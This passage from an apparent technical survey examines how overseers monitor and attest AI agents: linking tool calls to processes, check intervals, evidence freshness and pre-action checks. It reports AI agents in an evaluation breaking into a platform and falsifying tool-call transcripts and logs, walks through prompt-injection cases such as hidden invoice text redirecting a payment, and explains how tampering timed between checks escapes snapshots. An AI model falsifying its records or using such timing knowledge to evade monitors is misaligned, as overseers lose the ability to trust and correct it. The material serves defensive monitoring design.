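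The process tree doesn't help if one runtime handles several jobs, because all their processes have the same parent. The overseer could then look at timing and assume that a process belongs to the request that came just before it. This goes wrong on a busy machine. If unrelated processes of the same kind start at an average rate of *r* per second, independently of one another, the chance that at least one starts within a window of *w* seconds is

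*1 − e^(−r × w)*

If a runtime's other jobs start four text-recognition programs a second on average, the chance that at least one starts within a given window is 33% for 100 milliseconds and 86% for 500 milliseconds.

A shared request identifier lets an auditor match records from different machines without guessing. Model Context Protocol's tracing convention lets the runtime put an identifier called `traceparent` in a request's metadata, and labels such as an invoice number in an optional field called `baggage`. If the supplier tool passes the identifier to its database and the database logs it, an auditor can find the write that belongs to a particular lookup. But the purchasing department has to cooperate, and the altered tool in the example could leave the identifier out.

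Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, note that a matching identifier shows that two records concern the same request, but doesn't prove that one event caused the other. The kernel's file and process records normally contain no such identifier, so the link between a tool call and a local process often has to be inferred.

### AgentSight

*AgentSight* describes a monitor that makes this inference automatically. It uses eBPF to collect two streams of events: the decrypted messages between the agent and its model, and the system activity of the agent's processes. It then combines three clues.

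1. The process that acted must descend from the agent.
2. The action should follow a model reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. File names, web addresses or commands in the reply should match the arguments of the later system calls.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated task.

The researchers tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model rated the record as a likely attack. In another, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The last case was a team of six coding agents, which produced 3,153 events even after merging.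 The record showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they needed the same files.

These cases show that a combined record can explain events that would be puzzling from one level alone. They don't show how often AgentSight links the wrong events or raises a false alarm, because the researchers didn't test it on runs with known answers. The paper says the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong because two jobs under one runtime could run the same command on files with the same name within half a second.

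To measure the overhead, the researchers ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without monitoring. With monitoring, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling 0.4%, for an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. A model's response time can easily vary by more than that, so three runs are too few for a precise figure, though they suggest the overhead is small.

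Delayed actions are harder to link. If the agent writes a script today and a scheduled job runs it tomorrow, the job has a different parent process and starts long after the model's reply. Cui and colleagues' file-marking method, described earlier, can make this connection, but they do not try to recover what the model intended.

### When to leave a link out

Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than a missing one, because it may blame one agent for what another did. Their program, ExecWeave, therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits. Let *K* be the set of observed processes that match the command and started within a time limit, which is three seconds by default and shorter if the tool reports its result sooner. The rule is

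*if K contains one process, link the command to it; otherwise make no link*

ExecWeave marks every such link as inferred and not as proof of cause. It also grades evidence from A (a system call that the monitor attributed to a process) down to D (an inference), with U for evidence it can't classify. A conclusion gets the lowest grade among the links it depends on. In the tidy.py case, the deletion could get an A if the monitor traced system calls, but the claim that the model's request led to it would get a D.

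The rule can still fail when the monitor misses a process. One of ExecWeave's collectors takes a snapshot of the running processes every *T* milliseconds, so its chance of catching a process that runs for *L* milliseconds is about *L/T*. With snapshots every half-second, it catches about one in ten 50-millisecond processes. If the collector misses the right process and sees one similar process, the rule links the command to the wrong one. In Wong and Chen's tests with artificial event records, the program made no link when two processes fitted and made a false link when the true process was missing.

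Their snapshot collector also slowed the test workloads by 62% to 409%. These workloads were small file operations and short-lived processes, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so the figures are not comparable with AgentSight's. But they do show that collecting host records without eBPF can slow some workloads considerably.

### Records from a real incident

Investigators had to join far more records after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of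 more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

The investigators reconstructed events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, the investigators could also study why agents had joined the attack, which a record of system calls and tool calls would not have shown.

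Some questions stayed open because the agents had been able to affect the records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification might be undetectable from the transcript. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had also gained administrator rights on the system that held the messages, and the investigators' copy dates from 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

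In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents changed some action logs they could access, but that the transcripts did not come from those logs. With a separate host record that the agents couldn't change, the investigators could have compared the falsified entries with the programs that ran.

The volume of material also limited the investigation. The investigators had AI agents read most of it, using one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators say these agents made errors and may have slanted the findings.

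### A gateway that reads traffic breaks the attested connection

An overseer who wants evidence from both levels faces a conflict, because a gateway has to decrypt tool calls to read them, and decrypting them breaks the tie between a hardware report and the connection.

Spina and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of the architecture that better software cannot remove. They expect it to affect most real deployments, because many common load balancers, web firewalls and content delivery networks also decrypt traffic. Their framework includes three remedies.

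| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An inner encrypted channel | The client and the TEE agree on a second key, and the hardware report covers that key | There is no standard for it yet, both ends need extra software, and the gateway cannot read the inner messages |
| An attested gateway | The operator attests the gateway, which then connects to the TEE over an attested connection | The client has to trust the gateway to work correctly, and the operator must control the gateway |
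| Pass-through | A simpler load balancer forwards the connection without decrypting it | The operator can no longer inspect headers, filter requests or route them by web address |

The inner channel and pass-through restore the tie between the report and the connection, but the gateway can then no longer inspect the traffic, which was its purpose. The attested gateway can still inspect the traffic, but it gives the bank a weaker guarantee. The company could strengthen that guarantee by running the gateway in its own TEE and publishing the gateway's code, so the bank could check which program was reading the traffic.

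Another option is to record messages inside the agent's TEE before encryption, as CORDE does with its disclosure log. The connection to the bank can then stay encrypted end to end. However, the overseer also has to trust the recording software, and an attacker who took over the protected machine might be able to bypass it.

Spina and colleagues allow an operator to use direct connections for some clients and a gateway for others, as long as it discloses what each route guarantees. The invoice company mainly wants to inspect messages to the mail and supplier tools, so it could use a decrypting gateway for those and a pass-through connection to the bank. It would then have to get the details of each transfer from the bank's records or from software inside the TEE.

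### An approved agent with the wrong aim

An invoice for €4,800 arrives by email. Hidden text in the attachment states that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The model treats this as true and sends the payment to the new account.

The files, prompt and model all match their approved versions, and both the gateway and the host record an ordinary payment. ATI's checks also did almost nothing against prompt injection in the experiments described earlier.

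Spina and colleagues say infrastructure attestation cannot cover prompt injection. They also exclude attacks that change only data, such as switching a user's status to administrator, because the program runs normally with the altered value. Their behaviour monitoring misses an attacker who stays within the expected profile. It also misses information hidden inside permitted traffic, unless the operator also checks the content.

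This can happen without an attack on the agent. Training might have given the model a tendency to clear the queue quickly and approve doubtful invoices. The digest of its weights would still match, because the model already had that tendency when the company approved it.

Other checks can detect some of these payments. A rule that compared the account number with the supplier register would have stopped the €4,800 transfer, as long as the register was correct. Nobody would have needed to know the agent's purpose, because here the wrong aim led to a payment that the company could distinguish from a legitimate one.

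### Does a theorem set the limit?

Fernandez (2026) presents a theorem of "attestation insufficiency" in *Reconstructive Authority Model*. Let *S_r* be every fact that bears on whether an action is valid, and *S_p* the part of it that the evidence proves. According to the theorem, a system that decides from *S_p* alone cannot guarantee that the actions it approves are valid.

1. No finite set of observations captures every relevant fact, so *S_p* leaves something out. Fernandez takes this from an earlier paper of his.
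2. Take a case in which the system approves an action on the evidence in *S_p*.
3. Choose a missing fact and give it a value that makes the action invalid. In Fernandez's example, an agent has approval for a $10,000 transfer when a regulatory warning appears that the evidence doesn't cover.
4. The evidence is the same as before, so the system still approves the action.

The core of the argument is simpler than the paper's notation. Write *o(s)* for the evidence that an overseer gets when the real state is *s*, and *G* for any rule that turns evidence into a decision. Then

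*if o(s₁) = o(s₂), then G(o(s₁)) = G(o(s₂))*

If the action is valid in *s₁* and invalid in *s₂*, the rule must be wrong in one of them. This holds whether *G* is a cryptographic check, a language model or a person. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the chance of approval would be the same in both states.

This core is correct, but the theorem applies less broadly than it sounds, because Step 3 works only if the action's validity depends on the missing fact and that fact can change without changing any of the evidence. A gap in the evidence doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, if the bank only wants to know whether the server started with an approved kernel, a signed boot log can be enough to establish this, provided the bank trusts the hardware and firmware, even if other facts about the agent remain unknown.

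A rule can also avoid approving invalid actions by refusing more often, or in the extreme case by refusing everything. So the theorem describes a trade-off. When two states look alike, a rule must either allow both the valid action and the invalid one or block both.

The Reconstructive Authority Model (RAM), the alternative that Fernandez proposes, has the same limit. For each type of action, RAM lists the facts that must be known and refuses the action if any is missing. It can also allow a smaller action, such as preparing a transfer without sending it. This is sensible, but RAM's decisions still depend on what it can observe. If the designers forget to list a relevant fact, RAM will approve the action in both of two states that differ only in that fact.

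Fernandez's simulation doesn't test this risk. It ran 100,000 steps at each level of coverage. With a tenth of the relevant state covered, 42.3% of the actions that the attestation rule approved were invalid, while RAM approved no invalid actions and refused no valid ones. According to the paper, RAM's list exactly matched the facts that determined validity in the simulation, so the design guaranteed this result.

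Even with full coverage, 23.3% of the attestation rule's approvals were invalid, because the rule accepted an action whenever a fact was uncertain. A real verifier could refuse such actions instead.

### Which situations look alike?

An overseer can usefully list pairs of situations that call for different decisions, then check whether the available evidence distinguishes them.

| Two situations | Evidence that is the same in both | Evidence that could separate them |
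|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the €5,000 limit, or someone has deleted it | Program and image digests, and the agent's certificate | A digest of the prompt |
| The supplier tool only read the register, or it also changed it | The agent's host record and the gateway's record | The database's own log |
| The invoice shows the supplier's account number, or a fraudster's | All digests, the amount and the connection to the bank | A correct register, or a phone call to the supplier |
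| Staff asked for the files to go, or a planted instruction did | The call to run tidy.py, and the deletions | The text that the model had read, and the staff's own account |
| The model has its operator's aims, or other aims that have so far led to the same actions | Every action so far | Nothing at either level until the actions differ |

Evidence can separate a pair without giving certainty about each case. For example, a company might have 1,000 payments that look alike on the existing evidence, two of them fraudulent. Approving them all lets both frauds through, and refusing them all blocks 998 legitimate payments. The company then checks whether it has paid each account before and finds that 20 payments, including both frauds, go to new accounts. Staff can hold those 20, phone the suppliers on numbers they already have, and let the other 980 through.

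The check leads to 18 unnecessary phone calls. It also depends on an accurate payment history and would miss a fraud that used an account the company had paid before. A more thorough measurement of the Python interpreter would not have distinguished any of the 1,000 payments from the others, because the same approved interpreter handled them all.

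## How often should checks run, and what is missed between them?

If someone deletes the €5,000 limit from the prompt file, a digest reveals the change only if the host computes it while the altered file is in place. Someone who restores the file before the next check may leave no trace. Shorter intervals narrow this gap, and a complete log closes part of it, but neither stops damage that takes less time than the interval. The invoice agent can send €4,800 to the wrong account in one call. For the agent's riskiest actions, a check just before each action helps the company more than a shorter interval does.

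### Snapshots and running logs

A snapshot shows the state at one moment, such as the current digest of the prompt file or the list of running processes. A running log records every event of a given kind as it happens, and the host sends new entries to the verifier at intervals. IMA's record of loaded files and the list of file accesses that AEGIS collects are both running logs.

Suppose the host takes a snapshot every *T* seconds. Someone makes a change at a moment unrelated to the schedule and reverses it *d* seconds later. The chance that a snapshot catches it is

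*P = min(1, d/T)*

If the limit is missing for 20 seconds and the host checks once a minute, the chance of detecting this is one in three. With a check every 30 seconds it is two in three, and with a check every 20 seconds it is certain.

A complete log records the change however brief it is, and the overseer learns of it at the next report, which comes *T/2* seconds later on average and at most *T* seconds later. A shorter interval therefore makes a snapshot more likely to catch a brief change, but with a log it only reduces the delay before the overseer finds out. With a suitable IMA rule, the log would contain the altered prompt's digest if the runtime read the file during those 20 seconds. If the runtime didn't read it then, the altered text wouldn't have reached the model.

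The interval still matters for a log if an intruder might take over the machine. Entries the verifier has already received are safe, and the verifier can use the TPM to detect deletions from the IMA log. A monitor that signs its records only when it sends them has no such protection between sends, so an intruder who controls the kernel could delete up to one interval's worth of records.

Some properties have no log of past changes, so a check shows only their current state. For example, the framework by Spina and colleagues computes a digest of the kernel's system call table and compares it with the value from start-up. An intruder who altered the table and restored it between two checks would escape detection. The same applies to most checks of a program's memory.

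### Checking a share of the calls

A company can also save effort by examining only some of an agent's tool calls, for instance when each examination needs a language model. If it examines a random share *p* of the calls, and *k* of the calls are bad, the chance of examining at least one bad call is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With 5% sampling, the company would have a 5% chance of examining a single fraudulent payment and about a 95% chance of examining at least one of 60 bad calls. On average, the first bad call it examined would be the 20th bad call made.

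Sampling therefore suits harm that builds up over many calls, such as copying a supplier register one entry at a time, but not harm that a single call can do. The company could examine every transfer and sample the register lookups.

The formula assumes that the examiner recognises every bad call it sees. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, and its mistakes are independent, *p × s* replaces *p*. With 5% sampling and an examiner that recognises 80% of bad calls, the chance of finding at least one of 60 bad calls falls to about 91%. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because an examiner that misses one disguised command will probably miss others like it.

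The agent must also be unable to predict which calls the company will examine. If the company examined every twentieth call, a hijacked agent could make its bad calls in between.

### What a shorter interval costs

AEGIS, which compares an agent's system calls with a profile, normally reports once a second. Its designers also tried other intervals on a real server (*Attestation is All You Need*).

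| Interval | Delay before detection | Verifier's processor load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delay is half the interval because every attack started midway between two reports. If attacks started at random moments, the average delay would be the same, but individual delays would range from almost zero to the full interval. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack at every interval, as expected, since it reports a log and running totals instead of snapshots.

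The load figures follow a simple pattern. If they are shares of one processor, each report costs about 0.4 milliseconds of processor time, whatever the interval. The load is then

*load = cost of one check / interval*

A central verifier serving 1,000 similar machines would need about 39% of a processor at one report per second. The designers say their single verifier is not yet suited to systems with thousands of machines.

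The table leaves out the overhead of the kernel probes, which run at every recorded system call regardless of the check interval. In a simulation of ten agents with mixed work, the total slowdown was 1.13% at one-second intervals, and it stayed between 0.91% and 1.60% as the interval varied from 0.1 to 60 seconds. Long intervals are therefore a poor choice for a monitor like this, because going from one second to a minute would reduce the slowdown by at most about a fifth of a percentage point while making detection 60 times slower.

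### Dividing a fixed budget

Other checks cost far more than 0.4 milliseconds, and an overseer with limited processor time has to decide how often to run each one. Suppose check *i* costs *cᵢ* seconds of processor time and runs every *Tᵢ* seconds. Let *wᵢ* be its importance, which combines how often the property changes without approval with how much harm each second of delay does. For changes that last until someone finds them, the average delay is *Tᵢ/2*, so the overseer wants to minimise

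*w₁T₁/2 + w₂T₂/2 + …*

while keeping the total load within a budget *B*:

*c₁/T₁ + c₂/T₂ + … = B*

At the best division, spending slightly more on any one check must reduce the weighted delay by the same amount as spending it on any other. Lengthening *Tᵢ* by a moment adds *wᵢ/2* to the delay and frees *cᵢ/Tᵢ²* of the budget, so the ratio of these two amounts has to be equal for all checks. It follows that

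*Tᵢ is proportional to √(cᵢ/wᵢ)*

and the budget fixes the scale:

*Tᵢ = √(cᵢ/wᵢ) × (√(c₁w₁) + √(c₂w₂) + …) / B*

Suppose the invoice company ran its own model. Checking the settings files takes 0.01 seconds of processor time, and hashing the model's weights takes 60. The company considers both checks equally important and allows them 1% of one processor's time in total. The square roots of the two times are 0.1 and 7.75, which add up to 7.85. Dividing that sum by the 1% allowance gives a scale factor of 785. The settings check should therefore run every 0.1 × 785 ≈ 78 seconds, and the weight check every 7.75 × 785 seconds, or about 1 hour 41 minutes.

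| | Settings check | Weight check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | 0.01 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Interval if both run together | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Best intervals | 78 seconds | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Share of the budget at the best intervals | 1.3% | 98.7% |

If the company ran both checks together, it would take 50 minutes on average to learn of a changed setting. Running them on separate schedules cuts that to 39 seconds and adds about 40 seconds to the average time to learn of changed weights. If the company thought a settings change was 100 times as important as a weights change, it would check the settings about every 9 seconds and the weights about every 1 hour 53 minutes.

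The rule changes if the overseer is worried about brief changes and has only snapshots. The chance of catching a change that lasts *d* seconds is *d/T*, up to a maximum of 1, so the best plan is to allocate processor time first to the check that catches the most per second of it. To catch every settings change that lasts at least 20 seconds, the company would check the settings every 20 seconds. This would use 5% of the budget and leave enough to check the weights every 1 hour 45 minutes.

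Both calculations assume that harm grows steadily with time, which is reasonable for an agent that leaks a few records a minute. But if an agent can do all the damage with its first payment, an average delay of 39 seconds is little better than one of 50 minutes.

### Intervals in current systems

Designers recommend intervals that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Keylime checks every 2 seconds by default. Spina and colleagues recommend 60 seconds for the runtime layer of their framework. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 to 60 minutes for a protocol that attests large groups of small connected devices, such as factory sensors.

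The number of tool calls that fit into an interval depends on whether a model or a script makes them. The invoice agent averages 5 calls a minute because a model has to decide on each one. A script that the agent starts can call a service repeatedly without waiting for the model. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 85 milliseconds for changing a firewall rule directly on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 12.5 milliseconds for a direct change in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The table uses these times for a script that makes one call after another.

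| Interval | Invoice agent | Script changing AWS firewall rules | Script making Kubernetes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (Keylime) | Usually none | 24 | 160 |
| 60 seconds (MITRE framework) | 5 | 710 | 4,800 |
| 30 minutes (ESAU, shortest) | 150 | 21,000 | 144,000 |
| 60 minutes (ESAU, longest) | 300 | 42,000 | 288,000 |

The services might rate-limit a script before it reached the larger numbers. Even so, a script could do a lot of damage within one minute, and it could make dozens of changes in a two-second interval.

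Two seconds is also too short for some hardware, such as Gedela and Yaswanth's desktop computer, whose TPM needed 2.1 seconds per quote.

Hsu and colleagues rejected Keylime's setting because a round is hard to finish in 2 seconds with many devices and slow networks. They add that earlier research offers no practical standard for choosing an interval. Their simulation suggests that they could have used an interval well below 30 minutes, since a round covering 100,000 devices took 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on how the devices passed messages. To make up for the long interval, each device also checks its own TPM registers every 2 to 5 seconds and reports any change. This helps as long as an intruder hasn't disabled the checking program.

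#### When the reports stop

An intruder might block the reports instead of falsifying them, so the verifier needs a limit on how long it waits for one. Spina and colleagues recommend twice the reporting interval. With 60-second reports, the system declares a failure and withdraws trust if none arrives for 120 seconds. In that time, the invoice agent could make about 10 calls, and a script could change about 1,400 firewall rules.

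A shorter limit would cause more false alarms. If the network lost one report in 1,000 at random, a limit that tolerated no losses would cut off the agent about 1.4 times a day, while one just long enough to tolerate a single lost report would do so about once every two years. Real networks tend to lose several reports in a row, so the second limit would cut off the agent more often than this estimate, but there is still good reason to allow one loss.

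The framework also requires operators to disclose the interval between checks, so a bank or other outside party can decide how much to rely on a verdict. Compliance statements based on the evidence should expire on a schedule tied to that interval, and a failed check cancels them immediately.

### How old can the evidence be?

For the party relying on a verdict, the age of the evidence when it decides matters more than the interval between checks. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, using the case of an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for priority. A roadside computer has to decide before the vehicle arrives, and it should do so only if its own software is intact. Keylime attests that computer every 2 seconds.

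The vehicle's distance and speed set the time available. A vehicle 50 metres away at 80 km/h arrives in 2.25 seconds. Let *D* be this time and *F* the greatest evidence age that the policy accepts. The researchers define two margins:

*response margin = D − (time of decision − time of request)*

*freshness margin = F − (time of decision − time of the evidence)*

The system grants priority only if the integrity check passes and neither margin is negative. This gives four outcomes instead of two.

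| Outcome | What went wrong | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Nothing | Change the light |
| Deny, integrity | A measurement didn't match | Investigate the machine |
| Deny, stale | The evidence was too old | Collect new evidence |
| Deny, late | The decision took too long | Send the request earlier or speed up the decision |

A system that looked only at the latest verdict would grant priority on stale evidence, and it would not separate the other two failures.

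The researchers set *F* equal to *D*, so the evidence could be no older than the time the vehicle needed to arrive. They combined a driving simulator with a real roadside computer and a real device for the vehicle, and measured the delay of 50 decisions. The delay was at most 0.56 seconds in 95% of them. For the vehicle at 50 metres, evidence collected 1 second before the request would be 1.56 seconds old at the decision, which is acceptable. Evidence collected 2 seconds before would be 2.56 seconds old, and the system would refuse the request.

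They then worked through 60 cases, one for each combination of four distances, three speeds and five evidence ages. A case counted as usable if at least 95% of the measured delays met both margins.

| Attestation interval | Usable cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| 1 second | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| 2 seconds (Keylime's setting) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| 5 seconds | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| 10 seconds (the longest gap the verifier tolerated) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

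Making every decision five times slower at the 2-second interval lost 19 cases, slightly fewer than the 22 lost by lengthening the interval from 2 to 10 seconds. The interval is much easier to change than decision speed, because an operator can set it without buying new hardware.

No case failed for lateness, and none could have under this policy. The evidence existed before the request, so its age at the decision was at least the time the decision took. Any decision that took longer than *D* therefore relied on evidence older than *F*, and the system would report it as stale. To see late decisions separately, an operator has to set *F* higher than *D* or collect the evidence after the request.

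The percentages depend on the 60 cases the researchers picked, so they don't predict how often a real ambulance would get a green light. The researchers also calculated the evidence ages from the interval, because Keylime reported times only to the nearest second. This probably matters little, because the relationship between interval and age is simple.

The bank faces the same choice without a moving vehicle. Suppose it accepts evidence up to 30 seconds old, needs 2 seconds to decide, and the company's server produces evidence every 60 seconds. Requests that arrive at random moments then find evidence between 0 and 60 seconds old, and the bank can accept only those with evidence up to 28 seconds old. It would refuse 32 out of 60, or 53%, even though nothing was wrong with the agent. To avoid these refusals, the interval must satisfy

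*T ≤ F − L*

where *L* is the time the decision takes. In this example, the server would have to produce evidence at least every 28 seconds.

### Changes between the check and the action

Even recent evidence can be out of date if the system changes after the check, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the host measures the prompt at 11:00:00, someone deletes the payment limit from it at 11:00:01, and the agent pays an invoice at 11:00:05 based on a verdict that was correct when the verifier gave it.

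The risk from accidental changes is small. If unapproved edits happen at random about once a week, the chance of one is about 0.01% in any given 60 seconds and 0.6% in an hour. But an intruder who knows when the host runs its checks will act right after one, and may need only a few seconds.

Hsu and colleagues say that their protocol defends against this problem, by which they mean that the next round will detect the attack. That could be an hour later, unless the device's own register check reports it first. The protocol does limit what the intruder gains, because the device needs a secret from its TPM to compute a new communication key at each round, and the TPM won't release the secret if the measured software has changed. The intruder can still use the current key until the next round.

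#### A check at the moment of action

The Sovereign Execution Broker, a program proposed by He and Yu, makes changes to systems for agents and checks the situation again just before each change. The agents hold no credentials for those systems.

1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as opening one port in a firewall to a particular range of addresses.
2. A separate service compares the proposal with the organisation's policy. If it agrees, it signs an approval that contains the action, the relevant state of the system, an expiry time and a single-use number.
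3. The agent later asks the broker to act. The broker checks the signature and expiry time, confirms that the request matches the approval, and makes sure that nobody has used the approval before.
4. The broker checks whether anyone has withdrawn outstanding approvals.
5. It reads the current state of the system and compares it with the state in the approval. If they differ too much, it refuses.
6. It obtains a short-lived credential limited to this action, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

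For the invoice agent, the approval could contain the supplier's account number. If someone changed that number in the register between approval and payment, the broker would detect the difference and refuse the payment. If the number was already false at approval, the approved number would match the register and the payment would go through.

The prototype added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, across 5,000 trials of each. Reading the current state took 85.3 milliseconds, the largest part of the AWS delay. A person making a bank transfer would not notice either delay.

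The comparison in step 5 should cover only the facts that could make the action wrong. When He and Yu allowed no differences, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, because even an edited description counted as a change.

Withdrawing approvals in step 4 still relies on a timer. The broker fetches the latest withdrawals every 5 seconds, and a withdrawal took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most to take effect. These times match the *T/2* rule plus a short network delay. If the broker can't reach the service that announces withdrawals, it refuses all requests once the last update it received is 5 seconds old.

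A small gap remains between reading the state and making the change. On AWS, the broker takes a median of 47 milliseconds to obtain a credential during that gap, and cloud services sometimes report a slightly outdated state. AWS credentials also last at least 15 minutes, so a stolen one could outlive the approval, although it would work only for the approved kind of action. Only the target system can close the gap completely, by checking and acting in a single step. For example, a payment system could accept an instruction to pay an invoice only if the registered account number still matches the approved one, and block changes to the number until the payment is finished.

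The broker checks the action and its surroundings, but not the agent's software. To cover the software, the company could also require fresh host evidence before each transfer. This would take longer, since the PRA-TLS prototype described earlier needed 1.3 seconds to set up a connection with new measurements. If the invoice agent makes one transfer every two minutes, it would need 720 checks a day. Checking every 60 seconds instead would take 1,440 checks a day, and the evidence could be up to a minute old when a transfer is made.

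Checks that use fewer resources can run before every call. Metere's software rechecks a tool server's signed document each time the agent uses a tool, so that approval of a connection doesn't last indefinitely. By contrast, in the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, ATI checked an agent's configuration only when a request entered the federation, and did not check the agents the request reached later.

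### Checks on change, on demand and at random

A host can also send a report as soon as it notices a change. This avoids the average wait of *T/2* and produces no traffic while nothing changes. The invoice company's host could report the prompt's new digest as soon as IMA logged it, and the verifier could suspend payments within a second or so. But the verifier receives nothing if the files are unchanged, and also receives nothing if an intruder has stopped the reporting program. The host therefore also needs to send signed messages at regular intervals, with a limit on how long the verifier waits for one.

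On-demand checks run when the overseer chooses. Spina and colleagues recommend supporting them for security alerts, audits and incidents, using the same evidence and rules as scheduled checks. If researchers announced that a popular email package was malicious, the company could check all its agents at once instead of waiting for the next round. The evidence is produced after the request, so it can't be stale unless the check itself is slow. Nikou and colleagues suggest using on-demand evidence for the traffic light, but they haven't tested it. A TPM that needs 2 seconds per quote can answer only about 30 requests a minute, so the operator has to limit who can make them.

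Random timing helps against an intruder who knows the schedule. With a snapshot exactly once a minute, such an intruder can start just after one and finish before the next, and any change shorter than a minute escapes every time. The company could instead draw each gap at random from an exponential distribution with an average of *T* seconds. The time since the last check then gives no clue about the next one, and the chance of catching a change that lasts *d* seconds is

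*1 − e^(−d/T)*

| | Fixed timer, 60 seconds | Random timer, 60 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20-second change, intruder doesn't know the schedule | 33% | 28% |
| 20-second change, intruder knows the schedule | 0% | 28% |
| 60-second change, intruder doesn't know the schedule | 100% | 63% |
| Average wait to find a lasting change | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

Random timing doubles the average time to detect a lasting change, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap between checks than a short one. With the same number of checks, the company could run one fixed check every two minutes and add random checks that average two minutes apart. It would then detect a lasting change in 44 seconds on average and two minutes at most. It would also catch a 20-second change at least 15% of the time, even if the intruder knew when the fixed checks ran.

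A check can also miss tampering if the intruder undoes it after the request arrives. If the host has ten seconds to answer, a program that notices the request might restore the approved prompt before the host computes the digest. Random challenges such as those in AEGIS therefore help only if the deadline is short, and a slow TPM limits how short the verifier can make it. A log that IMA has already recorded in the TPM avoids this problem, because restoring the file doesn't remove the entry for the altered version.
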